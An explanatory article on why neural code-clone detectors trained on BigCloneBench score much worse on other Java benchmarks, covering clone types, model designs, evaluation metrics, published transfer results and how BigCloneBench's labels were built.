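# Why code-similarity models trained on one clone benchmark score worse on others

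## What do code-similarity models do, and how are they scored?

Code clone detection is the task of finding pairs of similar code fragments, called clones, within one software system or across several. Clones are common because programmers copy and paste code and also write the same thing twice without knowing it. *Detecting Semantic Clones of Unseen Functionality* (Kitsios, Sovrano and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that clones make up 7% to 23% of a software system. *Can Neural Clone Detection Generalize to Unseen Functionalities* (2022) lists refactoring, defect prediction and plagiarism detection among the uses of clone detection. It is also used in security work. After developers at Microsoft found a snippet that could corrupt memory, a clone search found three more with a similar flaw.

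Neural networks now detect code clones almost perfectly on BigCloneBench, the standard Java benchmark, but much less well on other benchmarks. In *Zero-shot Evaluation of Deep Learning for Java Code Clone Detection*, Heinze (2026) retrained five networks on BigCloneBench and got F1 scores (which combine precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) between 0.93 and 0.95. On four other Java benchmarks, the same trained models averaged about 0.53.

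BigCloneBench is a collection of Java methods from about 25,000 open-source projects. The methods are grouped under 43 functionalities (programming tasks such as copying a file), and more than 8 million pairs are labelled as clones. Work on neural models often uses the much smaller CodeXGLUE subset, which has 9,126 methods and about 1.7 million labelled pairs and is named after the benchmark collection it belongs to (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2021).

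### Four types of clone

Researchers usually sort clones into four types:

- **Type-1:** the same code, apart from white space, layout and comments.
- **Type-2:** as Type-1, but names and literal values may differ too.
- **Type-3:** similar code in which someone has added, changed or removed statements.
- **Type-4:** code with dissimilar syntax that implements the same functionality. These are the semantic clones.

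The definitions of Type-3 and Type-4 clones are not fully settled. *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul, 2025) compares two well-known definitions of Type-4. Carter and colleagues (1993) required identical function and set no condition on syntax, while Roy and colleagues (2009) required the same computation in a different syntactic form. There is also no agreed number of edits that separates a Type-3 clone from a Type-4 one. BigCloneBench uses a similarity score instead. Pairs that share at least 70% of their lines or tokens are "strongly Type-3", those between 50% and 70% are "moderately Type-3", and those below 50% go into a mixed category, WT3/T4 (weakly Type-3 or Type-4). Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Code Clones with Graph Neural Network and Flow-Augmented Abstract Syntax Tree*, count 98% of the benchmark's clone pairs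 in this mixed category and treat them all as semantic clones.

Here is a small semantic clone in Java, two ways to compute the n-th Fibonacci number:

```java
static long fibRecursive(int n) {
    if (n < 2) return n;
    return fibRecursive(n - 1) + fibRecursive(n - 2);
}

static long fibLoop(int n) {
    long a = 0, b = 1;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
        long next = a + b;
        a = b;
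        b = next;
    }
    return a;
}
```

The two method bodies share almost no text. They return the same value when n is 0 or greater, but different values when n is negative. For n = −5, the first returns −5 and the second returns 0. If clones had to behave identically, this pair would not qualify, though most programmers would presumably call it a clone.

No program can apply even a strict criterion in every case. This follows from Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide, for all programs, any non-trivial property of what a program computes. Given any program P, we can write one method that runs P and then returns 0, and another that returns 0 immediately. The two methods behave identically exactly when P halts, so an exact equivalence checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no algorithm can do.

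People can still prove that particular pairs are equivalent (induction on n does this for the Fibonacci pair when n ≥ 0), and a single test can show that two methods differ. But a detector meant for arbitrary code has to approximate, and a trained one learns to approximate whatever its labelled examples have in common.

### From a pair of snippets to a decision

A neural clone detector takes two code snippets and outputs a score, which is compared with a threshold to decide whether the snippets are clones. The main types of detector differ in how they represent code and in how early they process the two snippets together.

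CodeBERT is a transformer, a network whose layers let each token of the input draw on all the others. *CodeBERT* (2020) presents it as one model for natural language and six programming languages. It was pretrained on 2.4 million functions with their documentation to fill in hidden tokens and spot replaced ones. It is trained to detect clones only during fine-tuning, which continues the training on labelled pairs of snippets. In the set-up that Kitsios and colleagues describe, the two snippets go in as a single sequence with a separator between them. The network produces one vector for the pair, and a final layer converts it into a probability that the pair is a clone. Because both snippets are in the same input, each layer can compare a loop in one with a loop in the other.

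Papers use the name "CodeBERT" for more than one setup, though, so CodeBERT scores from different papers may not be for the same detector. Lu and colleagues write that their baseline encodes the code, then compares the representations using a small feed-forward network or an inner product. Kitsios and colleagues trained only the last layer in their own experiments, to avoid overfitting a small dataset.

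A second family starts from the abstract syntax tree, which a compiler builds from source code, with statements as branches and names and literals as leaves. ASTNN cuts this tree into one small tree per statement, encodes each, and runs a recurrent network over the sequence to get one vector per snippet. To compare two snippets, it subtracts one vector from the other and feeds the difference to a final layer that outputs a number between 0 and 1.

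FA-AST+GMN, the model of Wang and colleagues, keeps the syntax tree whole and adds edges to it. Some edges connect each use of a variable to its next use. Others follow the order of execution, for instance from an `if` condition to each of its branches, or from a `while` condition to the loop body and back. A graph matching network then updates a vector for each node over four rounds, using the node's neighbours and similar nodes in the other snippet's graph. Finally, it pools the node vectors into one vector per snippet and compares the two. Sharing information between the graphs seems to improve the score considerably. When Wang and colleagues fed the same graphs to a network without this exchange, F1 on BigCloneBench was 0.88 instead of 0.95.

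That final comparison uses cosine similarity, which is also the decision rule of the third family, the embedding models. For two vectors u and v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. *UniXcoder* (2022) averages the last-layer token vectors of each snippet and uses the cosine of the two averages as the clone probability. Its F1 on BigCloneBench is 0.952. *GraphCodeBERT* (2020) adds information about how values flow between variables and uses a dot product instead of a cosine. In the paper's example, the model gives a score of 0.983 to two Java methods that both download the content of a URL and return it as a string.

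Embedding snippets separately takes less computation when there are many to compare. To compare all 9,126 methods of the CodeXGLUE subset with one another, an embedding model needs 9,126 passes through the network, followed by arithmetic that takes little compute. A model that takes both snippets together needs one pass for each of about 41.6 million pairs.

Researchers also choose the threshold. Kitsios and colleagues set it at 0.5 for the cosine-based detectors they built, while Wang and colleagues tuned theirs on validation data. The choice affects some models more than others. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the graph matching network stayed near its best F1 at any threshold from −0.5 to 0.75, while the version without the exchange between graphs did well only between 0.5 and 0.75. They warn that a threshold tuned on validation data may not suit test data with a different distribution.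 Data from another benchmark can differ from the validation data much more than test data from the same benchmark does.

A conventional detector such as NiCad works without labelled pairs. It uses fixed rules to normalise the layout, names and literals in two code fragments, then measures the length of the longest sequence they still share.

### The scores

Suppose a model has scored ten pairs, five clones and five non-clones. The clones got 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30. The non-clones got 0.85, 0.55, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10. A threshold of 0.5 produces this confusion matrix:

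| | Output "clone" | Output "not a clone" |
|---|---|---|
| Really a clone | 4 true positives (TP) | 1 false negative (FN) |
| Really not a clone | 2 false positives (FP) | 3 true negatives (TN) |

Precision is the share of "clone" outputs that are correct, here 4 of 6. Recall is the share of real clones that the model finds, 4 of 5. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average is. The false-positive rate, or fall-out, is the share of non-clones that the model labels as clones, 2 of 5.

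The next table works these out, along with two further measures and the same figures for a detector that answers "clone" to every pair.

| Measure | Formula | Model | Always "clone" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| MCC | (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)) | 0.41 | 0 (by convention) |
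| AUC | area under the ROC curve | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The formula for F1 leaves out true negatives, so correctly rejecting non-clones helps a model's score only by avoiding false positives. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four cells. It runs from −1 to 1, and a detector whose answers have no relation to the truth scores about 0. In the example, MCC is (4·3 − 2·1) / √(6·5·5·4) = 10 / 24.5, or 0.41, much lower than the F1 of 0.73.

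All of these except AUC depend on the threshold. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 removes the false positive at 0.55, so F1 rises from 0.73 to 0.80 although the model is the same. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall on the vertical axis against the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis for every threshold. The confusion matrix above corresponds to the point (0.4, 0.8), and the threshold of 0.6 gives (0.2, 0.8). Random guessing falls on the diagonal, where recall equals the false-positive rate.

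The area under this curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen clone pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-clone pair, with ties counting half. The example has 5 × 5 = 25 pairings of a clone with a non-clone, and the clone scores higher in 20 of them, so the AUC is 0.80. A model with a high AUC and a low F1 ranks pairs well but has its threshold in the wrong place for that test. F1 alone cannot distinguish this model from one that ranks pairs badly. Heinze drew ROC curves for this reason, whereas the CodeXGLUE benchmark scores BigCloneBench entries by F1.

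### The always-clone baseline

The last column of the table deserves more attention than it usually gets. A detector that answers "clone" every time has perfect recall, and its precision is simply the share of clones in the test. Call that share p. Then

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

On a balanced test, p is 0.5, so the always-clone baseline gets an F1 of 1 / 1.5 = 0.667 without using the code. That makes it harder to beat than flipping a coin, which would get 0.5. On the CodeXGLUE test set, where about 14% of the pairs are clones, the always-clone baseline gets 0.24.

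An F1 score therefore means little unless the reader knows what share of the test pairs are clones. A score of 0.95 on the CodeXGLUE test set is far above what a constant answer achieves. In one experiment, Kitsios and colleagues trained ASTNN on BigCloneBench and tested it on 2,000 pairs from another benchmark, half of them clones. Precision was 0.494, recall 0.962 and F1 0.652. That F1 is slightly below the score for labelling every pair a clone. High recall with precision near one half is what one would expect from a model that labels nearly every pair a clone.

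### Three kinds of test

The same model can get very different scores depending on where the test pairs come from.

In a *random split*, researchers divide one benchmark's data at random into training and test portions. Wang and colleagues used 80% for training and 10% each for validation and testing. If the benchmark contains many copy-file pairs, some end up in training and others in the test, so the model is scored on a task it has already seen labelled examples of. Kitsios and colleagues reviewed nine leading neural detectors and found that all nine relied on this kind of test.

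A *cross-functionality test* scores a model on tasks that were not in its training set. Kitsios and colleagues took 23 functionalities from BigCloneBench, with 100 clone pairs and 100 non-clone pairs for each. They trained on 22, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for all 23. Sonnekalb, Gruner and colleagues (2022) had earlier tested CodeBERT on BigCloneBench snippets and functionalities that its training had not included, and F1 dropped significantly. "Unseen" here means only that the model had no labelled clone pairs for that task. The pretraining data may well have included a Fibonacci method, for example, without labels identifying its clones.

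*Zero-shot transfer* goes further by training a model on one benchmark and testing it on another, with no additional training in between. (Papers use the term differently. *UniXcoder* uses "zero-shot" for a code search task with no fine-tuning at all, while the detectors in Heinze's experiments had all been trained on BigCloneBench.) The tasks change, and so do the origin of the code, the class mix and the rule for what counts as a clone. We can't tell from a low score alone which of these changes caused it. Kitsios and colleagues also count their own transfer test, on pairs of Stack Overflow answers, as a cross-functionality test. That is probably fair for most of the pairs, but the Stack Overflow benchmark does not sort its code by functionality, so some pairs may overlap with BigCloneBench's 43 tasks.

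## How far do scores fall on a benchmark the model was not trained on?

Heinze's zero-shot study, from April 2026, covers more neural models and more Java benchmarks than earlier transfer studies. Heinze trained five models on the CodeXGLUE subset: CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, UniXcoder, CodeT5 and FA-AST+GMN. CodeT5, a transformer pretrained to turn one sequence into another, has 220 million parameters, while CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and UniXcoder, the other transformers, have 125 million each.

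### The four test sets

Each test set has its own rule for what counts as a clone. The table follows Heinze's descriptions.

| Test set | Source of the code | Clone pairs | Non-clone pairs | Clones / non-clones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticCloneBench | Stack Overflow answers | Answers to the same question, confirmed by two judges | Snippets taken from different clone pairs | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| SeSaMe | Large open-source Java projects, such as Google's Guava library | Most judges found the methods similar in goals, operations and effects | Most judges found them dissimilar in all three | 66 / 546 |
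| FEMPD | IJADataset, the collection of projects behind BigCloneBench | Same signature, same behaviour in generated tests, equivalent on manual inspection | Presumably pairs that passed the tests but not the inspection | 1,342 / 852 |
| ProjectCodeNet | Submissions to the AIZU and AtCoder programming contests | Accepted solutions to the same task | Accepted solutions to different tasks | 1,000 / 1,000 |

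SemanticCloneBench pairs answers to the same question, on the assumption that two correct answers do the same job. It excludes pairs that looked alike and contains no non-clones. Heinze therefore made some, using a method proposed in *CodeBERT for code clone detection* (Arshad, Abid and Shamail, 2022). The method splits the list of clone pairs in half and matches the first snippet of each pair in one half with the first snippet of a pair in the other. Matching the second snippets the same way brings the total to 1,000 non-clones. Each non-clone combines answers to different questions, so it should usually be easy to tell from a clone.

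SeSaMe's non-clones are probably harder. The dataset consists of pairs of methods with similar documentation comments, so even the pairs that people judged dissimilar tend to have something in common. The published version has 857 pairs with the judges' ratings. Heinze kept only those that a majority rated similar on all three dimensions, or dissimilar on all three. This removed 245 less clear-cut pairs and left very few clones.

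Of the four, FEMPD has the strictest definition of a clone. It draws on the same collection of projects as BigCloneBench, so the two differ mainly in how they define a clone rather than in the kind of code. If FEMPD's non-clones are pairs that passed the generated tests, they are hard to tell from clones, because the two methods differ somewhere but have the same parameter and return types and gave the same results on every test.

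ProjectCodeNet is the least like production code. Its contest submissions often contain several methods, but BigCloneBench pairs single methods, so Heinze kept only submissions with one method.

### What happened to the neural models

Each cell below lists precision, recall and F1, in that order. The first column of scores gives results for the in-benchmark test on CodeXGLUE's 415,416 test pairs. The last three rows cover conventional detectors.

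| Detector | BigCloneBench | SemanticCloneBench | SeSaMe | FEMPD | ProjectCodeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.92 / 0.96 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.74 / 0.62 | 0.15 / 0.94 / 0.26 | 0.62 / 0.97 / 0.76 | 0.53 / 0.81 / 0.64 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.94 / 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.72 / 0.45 / 0.56 | 0.33 / 0.39 / 0.36 | 0.64 / 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.61 / 0.53 / 0.57 |
| UniXcoder | 0.93 / 0.95 / 0.94 | 0.78 / 0.53 / 0.63 | 0.55 / 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.67 / 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.51 / 0.78 / 0.62 |
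| CodeT5 | 0.96 / 0.94 / 0.95 | 0.78 / 0.28 / 0.41 | 0.29 / 0.11 / 0.16 | 0.67 / 0.40 / 0.50 | 0.56 / 0.73 / 0.63 |
| FA-AST+GMN | 0.93 / 0.94 / 0.93 | 0.80 / 0.38 / 0.52 | 0.61 / 0.53 / 0.57 | 0.70 / 0.54 / 0.61 | 0.75 / 0.17 / 0.28 |
| NiCad | 0.92 / 0.01 / 0.01 | 1.00 / 0.02 / 0.04 | 1.00 / 0.45 / 0.63 | 0.62 / 0.18 / 0.28 | 1.00 / 0.02 / 0.04 |
| NIL | 0.91 / 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.99 / 0.14 / 0.25 | 1.00 / 0.53 / 0.69 | 0.66 / 0.34 / 0.45 | 0.87 / 0.19 / 0.31 |
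| StoneDetector | 0.90 / 0.01 / 0.02 | 1.00 / 0.05 / 0.09 | 1.00 / 0.30 / 0.47 | 0.70 / 0.41 / 0.52 | 0.98 / 0.10 / 0.18 |

Heinze reports that the neural models' average F1 fell by about 41%, from 0.94 to 0.53. That figure is the difference in percentage points, and the fall relative to the starting score is about 44%.

Every model's F1 fell on every test set, but the size of the drop varied a lot. The smallest drop was CodeBERT's on FEMPD, from 0.94 to 0.76, and 0.76 only equals the F1 of a baseline that labels every pair a clone. The largest was CodeT5's on SeSaMe, from 0.95 to 0.16.

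The models' scores on BigCloneBench were within 0.02 of one another and did not predict which model would transfer best. CodeT5 tied for the highest score on BigCloneBench but had the lowest average on the other datasets, 0.43. UniXcoder had the highest average, 0.62, though it came first only on SemanticCloneBench, by 0.01. CodeBERT had the best F1 on FEMPD and ProjectCodeNet, and FA-AST+GMN had the best on SeSaMe.

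The models also failed in different ways. CodeBERT kept most of its recall, which never fell below 0.74, but its precision averaged 0.46. On SeSaMe it found about 62 of the 66 clones but also labelled roughly 350 of the 546 non-clones as clones. CodeT5 mostly had the opposite problem, missing 72% of the clones in SemanticCloneBench, 89% in SeSaMe and 60% in FEMPD.

These tendencies varied by dataset, however. On ProjectCodeNet, CodeT5's recall was 0.73 and its precision only 0.56. UniXcoder changed in the same direction. Between Stack Overflow answers and contest code, its precision fell from 0.78 to 0.51 and its recall rose from 0.53 to 0.78. FA-AST+GMN changed in the opposite direction, and its recall on contest code was only 0.17. It had the highest precision of the five neural models on all four sets, which Heinze considers remarkable because it was the only one without general pretraining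 on code.

Nearly every contest submission reads input and prints output in much the same way, so solutions to different tasks may look alike to a transformer. This could explain some of the false alarms on contest code, but it can't be the whole explanation, because CodeBERT still did barely better than chance when a 2023 study, described below, removed the input and output code.

Precision is not directly comparable across the columns, because the precision expected from random guessing equals the share of pairs that are clones. Heinze likens a precision of 0.5 to flipping a coin, which is right for the two balanced sets, but guessing would give 0.11 on SeSaMe and 0.61 on FEMPD. CodeBERT's 0.15 on SeSaMe is slightly better than guessing, and its 0.62 on FEMPD is hardly better at all. The transformers' results on SeSaMe are still notably bad, because Heinze regards its labels as good and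 it consists of production code, which should resemble the BigCloneBench training data more than contest submissions do.

### The conventional detectors

Heinze ran three conventional detectors (NiCad, NIL and StoneDetector) on the same pairs, each with a fixed similarity threshold of 70%. NIL compares short runs of normalised tokens and is designed to find clones with many edits. StoneDetector, which Heinze helped to develop, compares fingerprints derived from the order in which parts of a method must execute.

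At that setting the three tools found about 1% of the clones in the CodeXGLUE test set, mostly because few of those clones have similar enough code. In *A Unified Model for Cross-Domain Clone Detection via Model Merging*, Roy, Roy and colleagues (2026) sorted the test set's 56,820 clone pairs by how many tokens the two methods share. Only 246 pairs reached a similarity of 0.7 on their measure, and 56,419 were below 0.5. NiCad normalises code before comparing it, so its similarities will differ somewhat from these, but a tool that requires 70% similarity could still have found few of the clones.

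The conventional tools did better on the other benchmarks than on BigCloneBench, though mostly worse than the neural models. SeSaMe was the only benchmark where NiCad and NIL had a higher F1 than every neural model, with 0.63 and 0.69 against 0.57 for the best neural model, FA-AST+GMN. That lead comes from precision. NIL and FA-AST+GMN each found about 35 of the 66 clones, but NIL raised no false alarms while FA-AST+GMN raised about 22. The set has so few clones that finding three or four more would noticeably change any of these scores.

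The conventional tools had close to perfect precision on SemanticCloneBench and SeSaMe, and at least 0.87 on ProjectCodeNet. On FEMPD their precision fell to between 0.62 and 0.70, about the same as that of the neural models. Methods that behave almost identically probably also share much of their text, so comparing text cannot separate FEMPD's clones from its non-clones.

Heinze concludes from the ROC curves, which cover every threshold, that NiCad generally outperforms the neural models in zero-shot tests. The F1 scores in the table do not support this, since NiCad's average over the four transfer sets is 0.25, lower than that of any neural model. NiCad's ROC curve was better than those of the neural models on SemanticCloneBench, SeSaMe and ProjectCodeNet. On FEMPD, all the curves were similar and poor. Among the neural models, UniXcoder and FA-AST+GMN had the best curves on average.

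Both results can be true because the F1 in the table describes NiCad at one strict setting, 70%, while the ROC curve covers a range of thresholds. At the 70% setting, NiCad flagged about 20 of the 1,000 clones in SemanticCloneBench and essentially none of the non-clones, which puts it in the bottom left corner of the ROC plot. Loosening the threshold flags more pairs, and a good curve means that these are mostly clones at first. NiCad's similarity measure therefore ranked the pairs well, but the 70% setting flagged only the few at the top of that ranking.

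Shared text ranks pairs well even in benchmarks whose creators looked for clones with little shared text, probably because the non-clones share even less. Two answers to the same Stack Overflow question are likely to have some method calls in common, while answers to two unrelated questions may have almost none.

The curves show what each detector could achieve with a well-chosen threshold, and choosing that threshold normally requires labelled pairs from the new code. This is true of both NiCad and the neural models, so the comparison does not favour NiCad. However, NiCad run at Heinze's fixed setting would get an F1 of 0.04 on Stack Overflow code, compared with 0.63 for UniXcoder.

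The conventional tools are also faster. Each took about one minute to test on the 415,416 CodeXGLUE pairs, while each neural model took at least an hour. Training the neural models took between 77 minutes for CodeBERT and about 44 hours for FA-AST+GMN.

### Earlier transfer tests

Researchers had found similar losses several years before. Arshad and colleagues took a CodeBERT model trained on BigCloneBench and tested it on SemanticCloneBench and on Java methods from Android apps. They concluded that it generalised poorly to unseen functionalities, with recall falling by 15% on SemanticCloneBench and 40% on the Android set. Heinze, summarising their results, gives recalls of 0.73 on SemanticCloneBench and 0.64 on the Android set. No single starting recall is consistent with both these recalls and the percentage falls, so the exact size of the falls is uncertain. Heinze also gives a precision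 of 0.87 and an F1 of 0.74 on the Android set, so the model did better there than the fall in recall suggests. Precision on SemanticCloneBench was 0.53. Further training on the target benchmarks restored much of the lost recall.

In *Investigating the Generalizability of Deep Learning-based Clone Detectors*, Choi, Fuke and colleagues (2023) tested transfer in both directions. They used ASTNN, CodeBERT and CCLearner, an older detector that counts tokens in eight categories and feeds the similarity of the counts to a neural network. Their datasets were BigCloneBench and two sets of contest solutions, one from Google Code Jam and one from CodeNet, the source of Heinze's ProjectCodeNet set. Each contest set had 275,570 clone pairs and as many non-clone pairs, all from 12 contest problems. Before testing, they merged helper methods into the main method and removed input and output code.

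The table gives F1, with MCC in brackets.

| Trained on → tested on | CCLearner | ASTNN | CodeBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCloneBench → BigCloneBench | 0.93 | 0.94 (0.89) | 0.90 (0.88) |
| BigCloneBench → Code Jam | 0.11 (0.16) | 0.67 (0.03) | 0.63 (0.10) |
| BigCloneBench → CodeNet | 0.36 (0.30) | 0.66 (0.01) | 0.65 (0.06) |
| Code Jam → Code Jam | 0.57 (0.34) | 0.52 (0.46) | 0.998 (0.997) |
| Code Jam → BigCloneBench | 0.12 (0.08) | 0.37 (0.00) | 0.61 (0.00) |
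| CodeNet → CodeNet | 0.57 (0.32) | 0.48 (0.43) | 0.999 (0.998) |
| CodeNet → BigCloneBench | 0.09 (0.05) | 0.09 (−0.15) | 0.65 (0.00) |

F1 and MCC rank the models in opposite orders when they move from BigCloneBench to contest code. ASTNN and CodeBERT kept about two thirds of their F1 scores, while CCLearner lost most of its score. But by MCC, ASTNN's answers on the contest sets had almost no correlation with the truth, and CodeBERT's had very little. Choi and colleagues ran CCLearner at the very strict threshold of 0.98 from its original paper, where it missed most clones but kept some ability to tell them from non-clones.

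Heinze later found a similarly poor result for CodeBERT on contest code. The model's precision and recall on ProjectCodeNet imply an MCC of about 0.1, compared with 0.06 in the 2023 study. The two studies prepared the code differently and drew different pairs, so the poor result is unlikely to come from a quirk of one test set.

### Transfer to BigCloneBench

The lower half of Choi and colleagues' table shows the same problem with training sets other than BigCloneBench. CodeBERT scored almost perfectly when trained and tested on the same contest set, presumably because the training and test pairs came from the same 12 problems. When tested on BigCloneBench, its MCC was 0.004, whichever contest set it had trained on.

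Its F1 of 0.61 to 0.65 there looks respectable only because so many of the test pairs are clones. With an MCC near zero, F1 can reach 0.65 only if clones make up about half of the pairs. They make up 14% of the CodeXGLUE test set, so the researchers must have used a more balanced selection.

Choi and colleagues also broke these results down by type of clone. CCLearner and ASTNN did well on BigCloneBench's exact copies (Type-1 clones) even after training on contest code. CCLearner's MCC was about 0.96, and ASTNN's was 0.71 or 0.85 depending on the contest set. Scores fell roughly as textual similarity fell, to about zero or below on WT3/T4 pairs. Across the five types tested, the correlation between MCC and typical token overlap was at least 0.97 for both detectors. Apparently, only the ability to spot similar text carried over from one benchmark to another, and conventional detectors already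 have that ability.

CodeBERT's MCC on BigCloneBench was about zero for every clone type, even Type-1, where comparing the two texts after removing white space and comments would find every clone. CodeBERT seems to have learned something from the contest pairs that was nearly enough to classify them but did not help on BigCloneBench.

ASTNN and CCLearner did very badly after training on contest code when they used the thresholds from their original papers, so Choi and colleagues searched for better ones. For ASTNN they settled on about 0.0001 and 0.0003, compared with the usual 0.5. Even with the new thresholds, both detectors' F1 within the contest sets was only about 0.5, so they had learned little that they could transfer.

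Roy and colleagues found the same weakness in 2026 with a harder test that also changes the programming language. They used CLCDSA, a dataset of contest solutions in which a clone pair is a Java program and a Python program that solve the same problem. About half of the pairs are clones, and no problem appears in both the training and test sets. The next table gives the F1 scores.

| Model | Trained on | BigCloneBench | CLCDSA |
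|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | BigCloneBench | 0.894 | 0.464 |
| GraphCodeBERT | BigCloneBench | 0.891 | 0.495 |
| UniXcoder | BigCloneBench | 0.940 | 0.269 |
| UniXcoder | CLCDSA | 0.259 | 0.924 |
| CodeBERT | CLCDSA | 0.000 | 0.924 |

UniXcoder has the best in-benchmark score of the three BigCloneBench-trained models but the worst score on CLCDSA, where it found only 18% of the clones. This test is less relevant than Heinze's to the everyday use of a Java clone detector, since the models had not been trained on any labelled pairs that included Python. But it shows that an in-benchmark score is a poor predictor of performance on a different kind of pair.

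The last two rows are more surprising because UniXcoder and CodeBERT failed in opposite ways on BigCloneBench after training on the same cross-language pairs and reaching the same F1 of 0.924. CodeBERT gave the BigCloneBench pairs an average clone probability of 0.03 and correctly identified none of the clones. UniXcoder gave them an average of 0.60 and found 79% of the clones, but its precision was 0.155. About 14% of the test pairs are clones, so labelling pairs at random would give a precision of about 0.14. Roy and colleagues suggest that UniXcoder's representations remain partly informative on unfamiliar code because its pretraining uses syntax trees. That may be so, but the low precision means that very little of this information affected its final decisions.

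### Clones written by a language model

GPTCloneBench tests how well models transfer to machine-written code. *Type-IV Code Clone Detection via Layer-Wise Non-Contrastive Representation Learning* (Marchezan, Delcourt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark's creators gave fragments from SemanticCloneBench to a GPT model and had it write new versions. They then filtered the output with tools, tests and manual checks, which left about 25,000 semantic clone pairs in Java, Python, C# and C.

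Roy and colleagues drew 10,000 Java pairs from it. Half were clones produced from the same prompt, and half were non-clones that paired code with different functionality. The models trained on BigCloneBench got F1 scores of 0.450 (CodeBERT), 0.390 (UniXcoder) and 0.376 (GraphCodeBERT). UniXcoder's precision was 0.505 and its recall 0.318. Because the test was balanced, this means UniXcoder labelled a little under one third of the clones as clones, and nearly the same share of the non-clones.

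This is worse than Heinze's results on SemanticCloneBench, the benchmark GPTCloneBench is derived from, where UniXcoder had a precision of 0.78. The difference is hard to explain, because non-clones from different functionalities should be among the easier ones and both studies trained UniXcoder to an F1 of 0.94 on the same subset. However, Roy and colleagues sampled clones more often during training to make up for their shortage, which may have changed what the model learned. High scores on GPTCloneBench are possible, since Marchezan and colleagues reached an F1 of 0.968 on its Java part with a model trained on clones written by language models, although their non-clones may have been different.

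Two earlier studies also used GPTCloneBench. In *On the Use of Deep Learning Models for Semantic Clone Detection*, Pinku, Mondal and Roy (2024) tested CodeBERT, ASTNN and FA-AST+GMN on GPTCloneBench and SemanticCloneBench. Heinze reports that they found a similar drop in performance after training on BigCloneBench. In *Are Classical Clone Detectors Good Enough For the AI Era?*, Alam, Roy and colleagues (2025) focused on nine conventional tools and found that the ones that normalise code well remained quite effective on GPT-written clones. Heinze adds that the study's two neural models, CodeBERT and ASTNN, had higher recall than the conventional tools but a precision of only 0.51 to 0.54.

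### Why the results for CodeBERT disagree

Four of these groups tested a BigCloneBench-trained CodeBERT on the Java part of SemanticCloneBench. Heinze collected the results:

| Study | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arshad and colleagues (2022) | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Pinku, Mondal and Roy (2024) | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Kitsios and colleagues (2025) | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Heinze (2026) | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.62 |

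The F1 scores are all between 0.56 and 0.66, but the precision and recall behind them differ widely. Two groups found a model that flags far too many pairs as clones, and one found a model that is almost always right when it reports a clone but misses half of the clones.

Differences in the non-clone pairs explain part of this. SemanticCloneBench has none, so each group had to construct its own, with no standard method. Marchezan and colleagues list three common choices: clones of Types 1 to 3, code that looks similar but does something else, and unrelated code. A detector will usually have higher precision against unrelated code than against lookalikes. Under the first choice, a model trained on BigCloneBench would lose points for reporting the kinds of pairs labeled as clones in its training data.

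But non-clones have no effect on recall. If all four groups used the same 1,000 Java clones, as seems likely, the difference between recalls of 0.47 and 0.74 must come from the trained models or their thresholds. The groups trained their models differently. Pinku and colleagues used their own subset of BigCloneBench. Kitsios and colleagues also used their own subset, and trained only CodeBERT's last layer. Heinze used the CodeXGLUE subset and followed Arshad and colleagues' method for obtaining non-clones, and the results of these two studies differ by at most 0.01 on all three measures.

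FA-AST+GMN shows the same sensitivity. On SemanticCloneBench, Pinku and colleagues got an F1 of 0.68 for it, while Heinze got 0.52, with lower recall and higher precision. For CodeBERT, the difference between the two studies is reversed. The fall in F1 on this benchmark is well replicated, at least for CodeBERT, but whether a model misses clones or raises false alarms seems to depend on training details that papers often treat as minor.

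## What do BigCloneBench's labels mean, and do other benchmarks agree?

A clone label in BigCloneBench means that someone looked at two methods separately and judged that both contain the same functionality, such as copying a file. Nobody compared the methods with each other. They may have little else in common, and such a pair would not count as a clone in most other benchmarks.

### How the creators built the benchmark

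Earlier clone benchmarks mostly consisted of clones that existing detectors had reported, so they could not show which clones every tool missed. Svajlenko, Islam and colleagues, in *Towards a Big Data Curated Benchmark of Inter-Project Code Clones*, set out in 2014 to build a large benchmark without using any detector. Their first version covered ten functionalities and the later ones cover 43. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul give the figures for the full version, and the procedure was as follows:

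1. The creators chose a functionality that open-source Java projects often need and wrote a brief specification of it. For Copy File, this was simply "copies a file".
2. They collected exemplar functions that do this job and nothing else. There are 101 in total, and 22 of the 43 functionalities have only one.
3. They searched the source code of the 25,000 projects for keywords and code patterns typical of the functionality. For Copy File, a method matched if it contained both "read" and "write", for instance. For bubble sort, they looked for assignments of the form `arr[j] = arr[j+1]`. The searches produced 77,933 candidate methods.
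4. Judges read each candidate and accepted it if it met the specification. Their instructions let an accepted method do other things too, related or not. They accepted 15,290 methods and rejected 61,756, and the votes were tied on the other 887.
5. For each functionality, every two accepted methods became a clone pair, with the exemplars counting as accepted. Each exemplar also formed a non-clone pair with each rejected method.
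6. The creators sorted the clone pairs into types by comparing their text automatically. The least similar pairs went into WT3/T4.

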